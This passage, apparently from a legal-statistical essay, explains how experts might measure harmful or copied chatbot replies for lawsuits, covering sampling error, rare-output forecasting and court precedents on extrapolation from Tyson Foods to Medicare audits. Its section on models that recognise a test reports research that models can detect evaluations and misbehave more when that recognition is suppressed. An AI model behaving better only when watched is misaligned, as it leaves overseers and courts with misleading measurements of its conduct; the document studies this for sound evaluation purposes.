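The model is also only part of the product. OpenAI's filter compares replies with a list of training passages that the model easily reproduced in internal tests. Testing the model without the filter will reveal copying that ChatGPT users would not have seen, while testing it with today's filter may miss copying that reached users before OpenAI installed the filter. A plaintiff should ask the company early to preserve each model, its hidden instructions and its filters, because nobody can repeat a test on a deleted model.

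Even with everything preserved, the same prompt can produce different replies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries on average. If the company runs it 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that every reply will be harmless. Getting only harmless replies would therefore be no reason to doubt a user's log of a harmful one.

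Most models have a setting called temperature that controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but its replies can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. They traced the variation to servers processing requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the calculations. A test at temperature zero also misses most of the unlikely replies that users sometimes receive, so an expert estimating how often those replies occur should test with the settings the users had.

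Testing many different prompts gives a more reliable estimate than repeating a few. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a harmful reply and the rest never do. An expert who tries 1,000 different prompts will find about ten harmful replies. An expert who tries ten prompts 100 times each has a 90% chance of finding none, and will otherwise report a rate of at least 10%.

### Models that recognise a test

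A model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it, which would make the measured rate too low. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test transcript the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

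A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) provides more direct evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved more in some cases. This effect is a greater concern for recent models than for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

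An expert with access to logs can check whether a test reproduces real conditions by replaying logged prompts through the same version of the model with the same settings. If 2% of the logged replies were harmful but only 0.5% of the new ones are, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the test has failed to reproduce those conditions. The model may have responded differently because of signs that it was being tested, or the expert may have left out part of the original context.

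### Forecasting harms too rare to observe

Even if a test finds no harmful replies, the model may have come close to giving one. For word-for-word copying, an expert with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a passage by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. If the model gives each of 50 words a 90% chance, it will produce the whole passage about once in 194 tries. At 80% per word, the chance falls to about one in 70,000. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this approach in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) and found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely.

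In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often very small models would choose a particular next word. The words they tested had probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran more than 4 billion random inputs to learn the true rates, but limited each estimation method to the computing power needed to run about 65,000. Some methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that led to the rare word and weighting the results. Others fitted a curve to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. A court would need to estimate more than the probability of one word, because encouragement of self-harm can take countless forms.

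*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the behaviour being studied. This probability is tiny for most prompts but much higher for a few. The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

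The researchers first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of this share should fall roughly in a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the highest scores in the test, then extend the line. The most dangerous of n prompts should score near the point where S is 1/n.

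Suppose an expert tests 1,000 prompts. The highest probability of harm is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. A line through those two points gives this forecast:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

The expert can also use the line to estimate the overall rate at about 1.3 harmful replies per million prompts, with over 90% of those replies coming from kinds of prompt that occur less than once in 1,000. Averaging the probabilities for the 1,000 tested prompts would give only about 0.17 per million, because the test is unlikely to include the prompts that cause most of the harmful replies.

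However, the forecast is sensitive to small changes. If the most dangerous tested prompt had a probability of one in 50,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million prompts would fall from 6.5% to about 0.55%, and the overall rate would be about one-eighth as high. An expert should therefore fit the line to more than two points and report how much the result depends on each point.

Jones and colleagues forecast for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. In their experiments on dangerous information, 86% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. That could be accurate enough to show that a harm is likely to occur somewhere in a large deployment. It would be a poor basis for calculating damages, since a tenfold error in the rate could turn $1 million into $10 million.

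A court that relied on such a forecast would have to accept that the tested prompts were a random sample of real use, or that the expert had weighted them to match it. It would also have to accept that the straight line continues beyond the data. That assumption could fail if a filter blocked the passages a model is most likely to reproduce, and the forecast would then be too high. If users found a new way around the safeguards and shared it online, the forecast would be too low. The court would also have to accept that the model stays the same and behaves in the test as it does with users.

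The tested range is small compared with the use of a popular chatbot. Extending a test of 68,000 prompts by a factor of 1,000 covers 68 million prompts, or about 40 minutes of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. The two 2026 methods described earlier, activation steering and weighted ensemble sampling, can estimate rare replies without extending a fitted line, but both need a representative set of prompts for their results to apply to users.

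An expert can test part of the forecast before offering it to a court. If the line fitted to 1,000 prompts predicts a highest probability of 1.7% among 100,000, the expert can run 100,000 new prompts and compare the result with the prediction. A close match would support a forecast for a million prompts much better than one for a billion.

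## When courts accept a sample as proof of wrongdoing

Suppose an expert reads one in every 100 of a chatbot's replies and finds 300 that copy song lyrics. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimated total of about 30,000. The 300 are in evidence, but nobody has read the other roughly 29,700 or asked whether the company has a defence to any of them. A court that holds the company responsible for all 30,000 is using extrapolation to prove liability (legal responsibility for a wrong).

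Many US courts let plaintiffs use samples to calculate damages, but courts disagree about whether samples can prove liability, as Vega (2018) explains in a law review note on health-care fraud. Neither judge in the two chatbot copyright cases has decided whether they can. The closest precedents concern wages, mortgages, medical bills and file sharing.

### Timing workers at a pork plant

Tyson Foods paid workers at a plant in Iowa for their time on the production line, but not for all the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Federal law entitles most workers to overtime pay after 40 hours a week. Tyson kept no record of the time spent on gear, so the workers' expert, Kenneth Mericle, made 744 videotaped observations. He estimated that workers spent an average of 18 minutes a day on gear in two departments and 21.25 minutes in the third, where workers slaughtered the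 hogs.

A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to the timesheets of 3,344 workers. For example, if a worker in the slaughtering department spent 39.125 hours on the line over six days and had already received an hour's pay for gear, the total was 39.125 + 2.125 − 1 = 40.25 hours, so Tyson owed a quarter of an hour's overtime. If the same worker had spent 38 hours on the line, the total would have been 39.125 hours and there would have been no claim. Fox found that 212 workers had no claim and calculated that Tyson owed the rest about $6.7 million. The jury awarded $2.9 million.

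In *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to two, over Tyson's objection that the average hid differences between workers. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the study was acceptable if every worker could have used it to prove a claim in a separate suit. Every worker could have, because they all worked in the same plant, did similar work and came under the same pay policy, so an average was informative about each of them. Tyson also hadn't kept the records the law required, so a worker suing alone would have needed the same study. The Court had held in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946) that an employer can't benefit from failing to keep such records.

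Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the times varied so much, from about half a minute to more than ten minutes for putting on gear at the lockers. If Mericle's averages were even slightly too high, another 282 workers would have no claim, bringing the total to 494, or 15% of the class. The jury evidently thought at least one average was too high, since it awarded less than half of what Fox had calculated. Chief Justice John Roberts joined the majority but doubted that anyone could work out which employees the jury believed Tyson had underpaid.

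The Court left the trial judge to decide what to do about uninjured class members. It could have settled that question in Labcorp v. Davis, but dismissed the case in June 2025 without an answer. Kennedy also declined to set a general rule for or against samples. He wrote that whether a sample is acceptable depends on why a party is offering it and what the law requires that party to prove. Tyson never asked the trial judge to hold a hearing on the study's statistical validity, so the decision gives little guidance on how good such a study has to be.

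### A formula for 1.5 million employees

Five years earlier, in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a sampling plan in a sex discrimination case with a class of about 1.5 million current and former employees. An appeals court had approved drawing a random set of claims, deciding which were valid and how much each was worth, and applying the results to the rest of the class.

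Suppose the court had sampled 1,000 of the 1.5 million claims under the plan and found 600 valid, worth an average of $5,000 each. Wal-Mart would have owed 1.5 million × 60% × $5,000, or $4.5 billion, without being able to contest the other 1,499,000 claims. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "Trial by Formula". Wal-Mart was entitled to defend each claim, for instance by showing that it had passed over a particular woman for a lawful reason. The justices agreed unanimously that the back-pay claims could not go ahead in this form. The 5–4 vote recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* was over whether the women's claims had enough in common to form a class.

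Kennedy explained in Tyson that the same test applies to both cases: whether a person suing alone could have used the evidence to prove her claim. Wal-Mart left pay and promotion to local managers, so a woman suing alone could not have proved her claim with evidence of how other managers had treated other women. The plaintiffs' own expert on workplace bias could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5% of Wal-Mart's employment decisions or 95%.

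### Twenty-one bank employees

U.S. Bank didn't pay overtime to 260 loan officers in California because it classified them as outside salespeople, who spend more than half their working time selling away from the office. A trial judge had 20 names drawn from a hat and heard from 19 people chosen this way, plus the two employees who brought the suit. All 21 said they worked mostly in the office. The judge concluded that the bank owed overtime to all 260 and awarded about $15 million.

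In *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2014), the California Supreme Court reversed an overtime judgment based on a sample of workers. The sample gave an average of about 11.9 hours of overtime a week, with a margin of error of 5.14 hours, or 43.3% of the estimate. At the two ends of that range, the award would have been about $8.5 million or $21.5 million. The judge had chosen the sample size without advice from either side's statisticians. In an earlier California case, *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, the two sides' experts ran a pilot study of 50 people, then questioned 295 and got a margin of error below 10%.

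OpenAI's estimate from 24 instances of copying has a relative margin of about 40%, almost as wide as the margin in Duran, so it would be a weak basis for deciding how many copies OpenAI was liable for.

The Duran sample was also skewed. After the clerk drew the names, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the class. Four of the 20 people in the sample left, compared with five of the other 250. If being in the sample had no effect on who left, the chance that four or more of its members would leave was about one in 450. Two of the four said in sworn statements that the employees' lawyers had urged them to leave. The judge also removed one person whose duties seemed unusual, and another ignored a summons to testify but remained eligible for a share of the award.

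On liability, the employees' expert claimed a margin of error of only 13%. With no exceptions in a sample of 21, about 13% of the class, or some 34 people, could still be true outside salespeople. But the bank had sworn statements from 75 employees who said they worked mostly outside. If all 75 were right, a random sample of 19 would miss all of them only about once in 850 tries. Either many of the statements were wrong or the sample was badly skewed. At least two of the witnesses contradicted their own signed statements at trial, which gave some support to the first explanation. But the judge refused to hear the evidence from outside the sample that could have settled the question.

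The California Supreme Court considered this refusal fundamentally unfair because the bank never got to show that it owed some employees nothing. The court left open whether a better sample could prove liability in such a case. The employees tried again with a new plan but failed to get a class approved. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank Nat. Assn* (2018), the California Court of Appeal said it had "scoured the appellate record in vain" for the plaintiffs' margin-of-error calculations.

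Duran is a state-court decision and doesn't bind Judge Lee in the Concord case, but its reasoning could help Anthropic. If the publishers used the 5 million records to prove infringements outside the sample, Anthropic could argue that because it isn't allowed to dispute that the records are representative, it must at least be allowed to challenge the labels, the weights and the treatment of the investigators' own prompts.

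### Pools of mortgages

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank Nomura sold securities backed by home loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies sponsored by the US government. The sales documents stated that lenders had made the loans "generally in accordance with" certain criteria for judging borrowers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had taken control of the two companies, sued Nomura and others over almost 16,000 loans in seven groups.

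In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (2015), Judge Denise Cote let the agency rely on a sample of about 100 loans from each group. The agency's statistician, Charles Cowan, sorted each group into four bands by credit score and drew 25 loans at random from each band. Another expert compared the files with the lenders' criteria and found serious defects in about 66% of the 723 loans he could check. Cote reviewed the evidence loan by loan and concluded that at least 45% of each group had defects that materially affected the risk. With 45 bad loans in a sample of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Even a 35% defect rate would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the loans "generally" met the lenders' criteria, so the sample was large enough.

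The sample could prove the claims because the false statement described each group as a whole, so the agency didn't have to prove that any particular loan outside the sample was bad. Cote also rejected the defendants' argument that Cowan should have sampled each lender's loans separately, since the claims were about the groups, not the lenders.

Cote's treatment of missing records is useful for the dispute over OpenAI's replaced conversations. In one group, so many files were missing that Cowan drew 196 loans to get 131 that experts could check. He chose the extra loans at random and compared the sample with the whole group on 11 measures, as he had for the other samples. Cote found that any remaining bias favoured the defendants. An expert could similarly compare OpenAI's final sample with all its retained conversations by date, length, model version and use of web search. This would show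 whether web searches are underrepresented, as the news organisations say.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld Cote's decision in 2017. It also criticised how RBS, which had helped to sell the securities, sampled the loans before the sale. RBS checked about 6% of the loans in two of the deals, partly by picking loans it thought risky. Roughly 32% failed in one deal and 16% in the other. RBS then overruled nearly all the failing grades, taking just over an hour in one deal, and did not ask for a larger sample. The judges held that this fell well below reasonable care. An AI company that finds many harmful replies in a small internal test, reclassifies them and releases the model could face a similar argument.

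Other courts have accepted samples of mortgages. In 2010 a New York judge let the insurer MBIA use 6,000 loans to represent about 368,000 in its suit against the lender Countrywide. In 2013 a federal court in California accepted sampled loans in the case In re Countrywide.

Courts have been stricter when a contract requires action on individual loans. Many sellers promised to buy back any defective loan once someone notified them of it. A sample can show that 45% of a pool is defective, but not which of the unchecked loans are. In a 2014 case against Bank of New York Mellon, which managed such loans for investors, the Second Circuit said that the alleged misconduct had to be proved "loan-by-loan and trust-by-trust". New York's highest court held in 2022, in a suit against DLJ Mortgage Capital, that the plaintiff had to identify each loan to the seller before suing over it.

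### Medical bills and clinical judgement

The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly bill the US government for money it doesn't owe. In a case against Life Care, a chain of nursing homes accused of charging for unnecessary care, the government reviewed a random sample of 400 patient admissions. It wanted to apply the results to another 54,396, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sampling, extrapolation to prove FCA liability approved by district court*. A sample that size has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, which is adequate if improper billing is common.

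In *United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America* (2014), Judge Harry Mattice of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee refused to exclude the government's statistical sample. According to the law firm Mintz (2014), he reasoned that the False Claims Act would be hard to enforce against large frauds if government lawyers had to build a separate case for every bill. Life Care could still challenge the method and call its own experts. *A Stratified Approach to Statistical Sampling* (National Law Review, 2015) describes this as the first time a court had accepted extrapolation to prove liability under the Act.

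The decision has two weaknesses as a precedent. It only let the evidence go forward, and Life Care settled for $145 million in 2016 before a jury could weigh it. It also relied on earlier cases about damages, but *False Claims Act*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the Act imposes liability bill by bill.

A Texas judge refused to accept a sample as proof in a 2016 case against Vista Hospice Care. A whistleblower's expert had reviewed the records of fewer than 300 of about 12,000 patients. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays for hospice care if doctors expect the patient to die within six months. The judge thought this prediction depended so much on the patient and the doctor that findings about one group of patients could not prove anything about the rest.

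In a South Carolina case against the Agape nursing homes, the judge rejected sampling because the patients' charts still existed and experts could read them. Reviewing the charts of more than 10,000 patients would have cost an estimated $16 million to $37 million, while the government put its losses at about $25 million. An appeals court agreed to consider whether sampling was allowed, but in 2017 it left the question open because the answer depended too much on the facts of the case. The government has continued to defend sampling. *The United States' Statement of Interest in Support of Relators' Objection* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) backed whistleblowers who were challenging a magistrate judge's order on the subject in Indiana.

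Better sampling can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as false. In a case against the hospice company AseraCare, the government's doctor reviewed the records of 223 of about 2,180 long-term patients and considered 123 of the 223 ineligible for hospice care. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a doctor's prognosis is not false merely because another doctor disagrees with it. Clinicians may similarly disagree about whether an AI's reply encourages self-harm. If a defendant's clinicians reasonably consider half of the flagged replies acceptable, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of how often clinicians disagree.

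### Shares of infringing files

Two file-sharing cases are closer to the chatbot litigation because both concern copyright and a widely used service. In Arista v. Lime Group (2010), record companies sued the maker of the file-sharing program LimeWire. Their expert randomly sampled 1,800 files available through the program and estimated that 93% were protected, or very likely protected, by copyright and not authorised for free sharing. Judge Kimba Wood treated this as part of the evidence that the company had intended to encourage infringement.

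In Columbia Pictures v. Fung (2013), film studios sued Gary Fung, whose websites helped people find files to download. The studios' expert estimated from samples that 90% to 96% of the material infringed copyright or very probably did. Fung challenged the expert's method, but the appeals judges said that even with the margins of error tripled, any reasonable jury would conclude that people used his sites overwhelmingly to infringe.

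Neither court used its sample to decide that a particular file outside the sample infringed. The percentages described the service as a whole, and the plaintiffs combined them with evidence of what the defendants had said and done. Music publishers and news organisations could also use a sample of chat logs as evidence of how people use a chatbot, but the numbers would help them far less. OpenAI's figure for copied news is 0.00012% of conversations. OpenAI could even use the reasoning from Fung, since tripling its 40% margin of error would raise the upper limit only to about 2.6 copies per million conversations.

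### Why some samples succeed

| Case | Sample | Population | What the plaintiff wanted to prove with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyson Foods | 744 observations | 3,344 workers | Time spent on protective gear | Accepted |
| Wal-Mart | None drawn yet | About 1.5 million employees | Who suffered discrimination, and the pay owed | Rejected |
| Duran | 21 employees | 260 employees | Where each person worked, and the overtime owed | Rejected |
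| Nomura | 796 loans, 723 with usable files | Almost 16,000 loans | Whether loans generally met the criteria | Accepted |
| Life Care | 400 admissions | 54,396 more | Whether bills were false | Allowed, then settled |
| Vista Hospice | Under 300 patients | About 12,000 patients | Whether patients qualified for hospice | Rejected |
| Lime Group | 1,800 files | Files offered on LimeWire | What people used the service for | Accepted |

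The kind of fact in dispute explains these results better than the size of the sample does. Nomura and Lime Group concerned facts about a whole population, for which a random sample is direct evidence. In the other cases, the plaintiffs wanted to use a sample to prove many separate facts. Wal-Mart could have objected that each decision had its own reasons even if the sample had included 100,000 claims. Tyson's workers still succeeded because their circumstances were similar and no better evidence existed.

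The wording of the law or contract determines what kind of fact a plaintiff must prove. If a state accuses OpenAI of falsely advertising that ChatGPT "rarely" discusses suicide methods with teenagers, the claim is about all of ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers, as in Nomura. Copyright law protects individual works, so a publisher must show that it owns each song and that someone copied it. Copies of 50 songs in a sample don't prove that Claude copied the other 449 in the lawsuit. The 15,000 keyword records are more useful than the random sample for proving that particular songs were copied.

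Whether checking every record is practical also depends on the kind of harm. At a minute each, one person would need about 4,000 years to read 500 million prompt-output pairs, so a plaintiff could fairly call individual review impossible, as the government did in Life Care. But software can compare every reply with 499 songs, and a judge who followed the Agape decision would ask why the publishers needed a sample at all. No such search exists for encouragement of self-harm, so plaintiffs would have a much stronger argument that checking every record is impractical. However, reviewers also disagree most about this kind of harm, so plaintiffs would face the objection from Vista Hospice.

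### Whether one model makes its replies uniform

Plaintiffs can argue that a chatbot is more like the Tyson plant than like Wal-Mart. Everyone using the same version of ChatGPT gets replies from the same model, with broadly the same hidden instructions and filters. No local manager decides how to treat each user. If the filter has a fault, the company built that fault into the product for everyone. Chance affects the wording of a reply, but the odds are the same for two people who send the same prompt in the same context. Sampling is designed to measure this kind of chance variation.

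The company answers that people send different prompts. In the earlier example of a chatbot that copies news articles, the probability ranged from zero for unrelated prompts to 10% for attempts to force copying, so the average didn't match any user's probability. Some defences also depend on the conversation. One user may have pasted in the lyrics before asking about them, while another may have been an investigator working for the publishers. Saved user information, long conversations and frequent model updates add further differences. A model is also far more likely to memorise a famous song than an obscure one.

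For claims about individual users, the company has the better argument. If a chatbot encouraged 2% of its suicidal users, a user with no evidence but that rate would fail the Tyson test, even though the same model answered everybody. Mericle's average was different because every worker spent some time putting on gear. An average of 0.02 harmful replies per user would misdescribe most users, who received none.

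A plaintiff could try to define a group in which the replies are uniform. Suppose 1,000 people asked one version of Claude for the full lyrics of the same song, and 95 of a random 100 received them. That rate is evidence of whether each of the other 900 received them too, much as Mericle's average was evidence about each worker. But someone has to find the 1,000 requests before drawing the sample, and software that can find the requests can usually also check the replies. Extrapolation would be most useful if the company had kept the prompts but lost the replies.

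If Magistrate Judge Wang finds that OpenAI destroyed logs it had a duty to keep, the news organisations could go beyond the request for sanctions and argue from Tyson and Mt. Clemens that a sample should fill the gap. The comparison is imperfect because federal wage law requires employers to keep records of hours, whereas copyright law doesn't require anyone to keep chat logs. The duty would have to come from the lawsuit itself or from Wang's orders. The California Supreme Court also read Mt. Clemens narrowly in Duran, as a rule that helps employees prove how much unpaid work they did once they have shown that they did some. On that reading, the news organisations would first have to prove with surviving logs that ChatGPT copied a given publisher's articles, and could use a sample only to estimate how often. They would also have to explain why copying was as common in the lost conversations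 as in the ones OpenAI kept.

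## When courts accept a sample to calculate money owed

Courts tolerate more uncertainty about how much a defendant owes than about whether it did anything wrong. In Story Parchment v. Paterson (1931), the US Supreme Court let a jury make a reasonable estimate of damages once the plaintiff had proved that the defendant caused some harm. Otherwise a wrongdoer could avoid paying for any harm that is hard to measure. Samples suit this kind of estimate. Awarding each claimant the sample average gives some too much and others too little, but these errors tend to cancel out in the total the defendant pays.

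The distinction is less clear when thousands of people claim a share, because some of them may be owed nothing. Two federal appeals courts faced this problem in the 1990s and reached opposite results.

### Torture claims against the Marcos estate

In *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996), a jury had found the estate of former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos liable for torture, summary executions and disappearances under his rule. Of 10,059 claims, the trial judge rejected 518 as invalid on their face. A computer picked 137 of the other 9,541 at random, and a court-appointed expert, Sol Schreiber, supervised sworn interviews with those claimants and their witnesses. The estate's lawyers chose not to attend.

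Schreiber considered six of the 137 claims unproven. He rounded this 4.4% up to 5%, removed 5% of the claims in each category, and multiplied the rest by the average award in the sample:

| Claim | Valid in the sample | Average award | Valid claims outside the sample | Total outside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 64 | $51,719 | 4,869 | $251.8 million |
| Summary execution | 50 | $128,515 | 3,184 | $409.2 million |
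| Disappearance | 17 | $107,853 | 880 | $94.9 million |

Adding the sampled claims brought the total to about $767 million. The jury that had found the estate liable then heard the evidence from the sample. It rejected only two of the 137 sampled claims and adopted Schreiber's figures for everyone outside the sample.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the method by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the estate had an interest only in the total, and that individual hearings would have occupied the trial court for years. It considered only the 5% estimate, because the estate had objected to the average awards too late.

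The 5% invalidity rate was more reliable than the averages. The exact 95% confidence interval for six invalid claims in 137 runs from about 1.6% to 9.3%. Each percentage point was worth roughly $8 million, so that range amounts to about 8% of the award. The average for disappearance claims came from only 17 claims but set the amount for 880 others.

Judge Pamela Rymer dissented. She accepted that Marcos had harmed many people, "but the question is which people, and how much", and thought due process required individual proof of both. The plan did leave open which people he had harmed, since everyone outside the sample whose claim looked valid on paper could share the money, including the 5% or so whose claims would have failed. Rymer also noted that the plaintiffs' statistician would normally have wanted a sample of 384 claims. That objection is weaker, because nearly all the claims were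 valid and he therefore needed fewer.

Hilao is a less secure precedent than it was, because the appeals court in the Wal-Mart case relied on it for the sampling plan that the Supreme Court later rejected as "Trial by Formula". It still matters in Concord v. Anthropic because Judge Lee's court is in the Ninth Circuit, which decided Hilao.

### 160 asbestos verdicts

A Texas trial judge faced 2,298 asbestos cases and calculated that trying ten a week would take four and a half years. He randomly selected 160 cases across five diseases and had juries set the damages in each. He then planned to give each remaining plaintiff the average award for the same disease, such as $543,783 for asbestosis.

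In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, rejected the plan to calculate damages from a sample. Texas law required each plaintiff to prove that a defendant's product had caused that person's illness. The trial judge had told the juries to assume that the plaintiffs had been exposed to enough asbestos, so no jury had decided causation even for the 160 plaintiffs in the sample. The court therefore reversed the judgments in the sampled cases too.

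The other ground was the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in most federal lawsuits for money. Juries had decided the losses of 160 plaintiffs, and the judge alone would have applied the average awards to the rest. The evidence that the averages fit the other plaintiffs was also weak. An expert had found that the sampled plaintiffs resembled the others on 12 characteristics, including age and smoking history, but the plaintiffs' lawyers had supplied the data, and no expert testified that the damages would be similar.

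Twelve of the 160 plaintiffs won nothing. The averages included those zeros, so the total might have been about right. But if the other cases were similar, about one in 13 of those plaintiffs would have received money that a jury would have denied them.

The Fifth Circuit distinguished Hilao because that case did not apply state law and nobody had raised the right to a jury. It also said it agreed with the thrust of Rymer's dissent. Earlier decisions had allowed averages for back pay in discrimination cases, but judges rather than juries decided the amount in those cases.

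Whether a judge or a jury sets the amount therefore matters in chatbot cases. In Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side can demand a jury to set statutory damages for copyright infringement, which fall within a range fixed by law. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under its main consumer protection laws. In those penalty cases, an extrapolated count would avoid one of the objections from Cimino, the one based on the right to a jury. In a jury case, a plaintiff could reduce this problem by presenting the sample to the jury that sets the total, as the Hilao plaintiffs did.

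### How Medicare recovers overpayments

Medicare receives over a billion bills a year and pays about 98% of them with minimal review, according to the Eastern District of California's *Ashli Healthcare, Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025). Medicare's contractors audit some providers afterwards. They check a random sample of a provider's bills, use it to estimate the total overpayment and demand that amount back.

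Three home health companies challenged the use of samples to calculate what they owed in *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan* (D.C. Cir. 1991). Auditors had checked 320 of the largest company's more than 10,000 bills and demanded over $1.5 million. They had checked 200 bills from each of the other two. The companies argued that Medicare law entitled them to a decision on every bill.

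The judges disagreed. They found the law required individual decisions when Medicare first handled a bill but did not address later audits, so they deferred to the government's reading. They described the result as a "monetized estimate" of overcharging, without a finding that any particular bill outside the sample was improper. They also expected small errors to balance out.

The estimate is only a presumption, and the provider can rebut it by defending individual bills in the sample, challenging the statistics, or drawing its own random sample and showing a lower error rate. It can also prove that enough of the unsampled bills were correct to make the estimate impossible. The court admitted that this would be daunting with thousands of bills, but thought it would be equally daunting for the government to check them all.

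Sampling is more settled in this system than in ordinary lawsuits, partly because the government is recovering its own payments through an administrative process, without a jury. A company accused of millions of unlawful chatbot replies has not agreed to such a process.

### Demanding the lower limit

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, usually demands less than its best estimate of the overpayment. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) directs contractors in most situations to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. That limit should fall below the true overpayment in about 90% of audits.

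If N is the number of bills, n the sample size, x̄ the average overpayment in the sample and s its standard deviation, the demand is roughly

N × (x̄ − 1.28 × s/√n)

Suppose a clinic sent Medicare 50,000 bills, and the sample shows an average overpayment of $60 with a standard deviation of $150. The best estimate is $3 million, but the demand depends on the sample size:

| Bills checked | Best estimate | Demand |
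|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3 million | $2.04 million |
| 400 | $3 million | $2.52 million |
| 1,600 | $3 million | $2.76 million |

The party that chose the sample size bears the cost of an imprecise estimate. CMS says the rule lets contractors recover a reasonable amount even when the sample is not precise enough to justify demanding the best estimate. Contractors may still demand the best estimate if it is very precise and they have sound statistical reasons.

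Changing the finding on a single sampled bill can greatly change the estimate. In the sample of 100, each bill stands for 500, so if the clinic successfully defends one bill that auditors had valued at a $300 overpayment, the best estimate falls by $150,000. In the case of Ashli, a California supplier of ventilators, auditors sampled 90 of its 5,545 bills and demanded about $1.35 million. Three rounds of appeals over individual bills cut the demand to about $1.09 million, though officials upheld the sampling method each time.

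### Recent challenges to Medicare audits

The deference in Chaves County mattered because the judges called the companies' argument "close". In Loper Bright (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Becker's ASC Review's *Chevron ruling could disrupt Medicare audits* suggests that judges may now examine Medicare's sampling methods more strictly. At least one administrative judge has declined to apply stricter review. RACmonitor's *Special Bulletin* criticises that decision and reports the judge's view that Loper Bright does not affect reliance on the agency's own manual.

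Congress has also filled much of the gap that the Chaves County judges found. CMS's *Change in Statistical Sampling Instructions* (2005) implemented a law that limits when contractors may extrapolate. The Eastern District of California reads that law as permitting extrapolation after an audit finds "a sustained or high level of payment error". Providers therefore probably have a better chance of success challenging the details of an audit than challenging sampling itself.

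Ashli, for example, complained that the auditors had left out bills for which Medicare paid nothing. If Medicare should have paid some of them, counting those underpayments would lower the estimate. The court held that Ashli had a constitutionally protected interest in keeping payments for properly billed claims, so the government had to give it a fair procedure. Bloomberg Law's *Home Health Company Sues Over Recoupment of Medicare Payments* (2025) reports that another company, Infinity Home Care, sued over a $34 million demand based on 72 rejected bills, which works out to about $472,000 per rejected bill.

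In a separate dispute, WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) reports that a Texas federal court struck down the rule for auditing private insurers that provide Medicare coverage. The court did so in September 2025 because CMS had not followed the required procedure for making the rule. The government's appeal was pending in March 2026, when scholars supported the appeal in Arnall Golden Gregory's *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

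### From a rate per million to a penalty

An expert can estimate a penalty by multiplying the harmful-output rate by the number of conversations and the penalty per violation. California's unfair competition law, for instance, allows up to $2,500 per violation. Suppose a chatbot has held 10 billion conversations, and a random sample shows a harmful-output rate of 1.2 per million. If a court treats each harmful conversation as one violation and imposes the maximum, the best estimate is 12,000 violations, or $30 million.

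If the number of conversations and the amount per violation are fixed, the interval for the penalty comes from multiplying both ends of the interval for the rate. The table uses exact intervals and assumes no labelling errors:

| Conversations sampled | Harmful ones found | 95% interval for the penalty | Penalty at the Medicare lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 3 | $6.2 million to $88 million | $11 million |
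| 20 million | 24 | $19 million to $45 million | $22.5 million |
| 250 million | 300 | $27 million to $34 million | $27.8 million |

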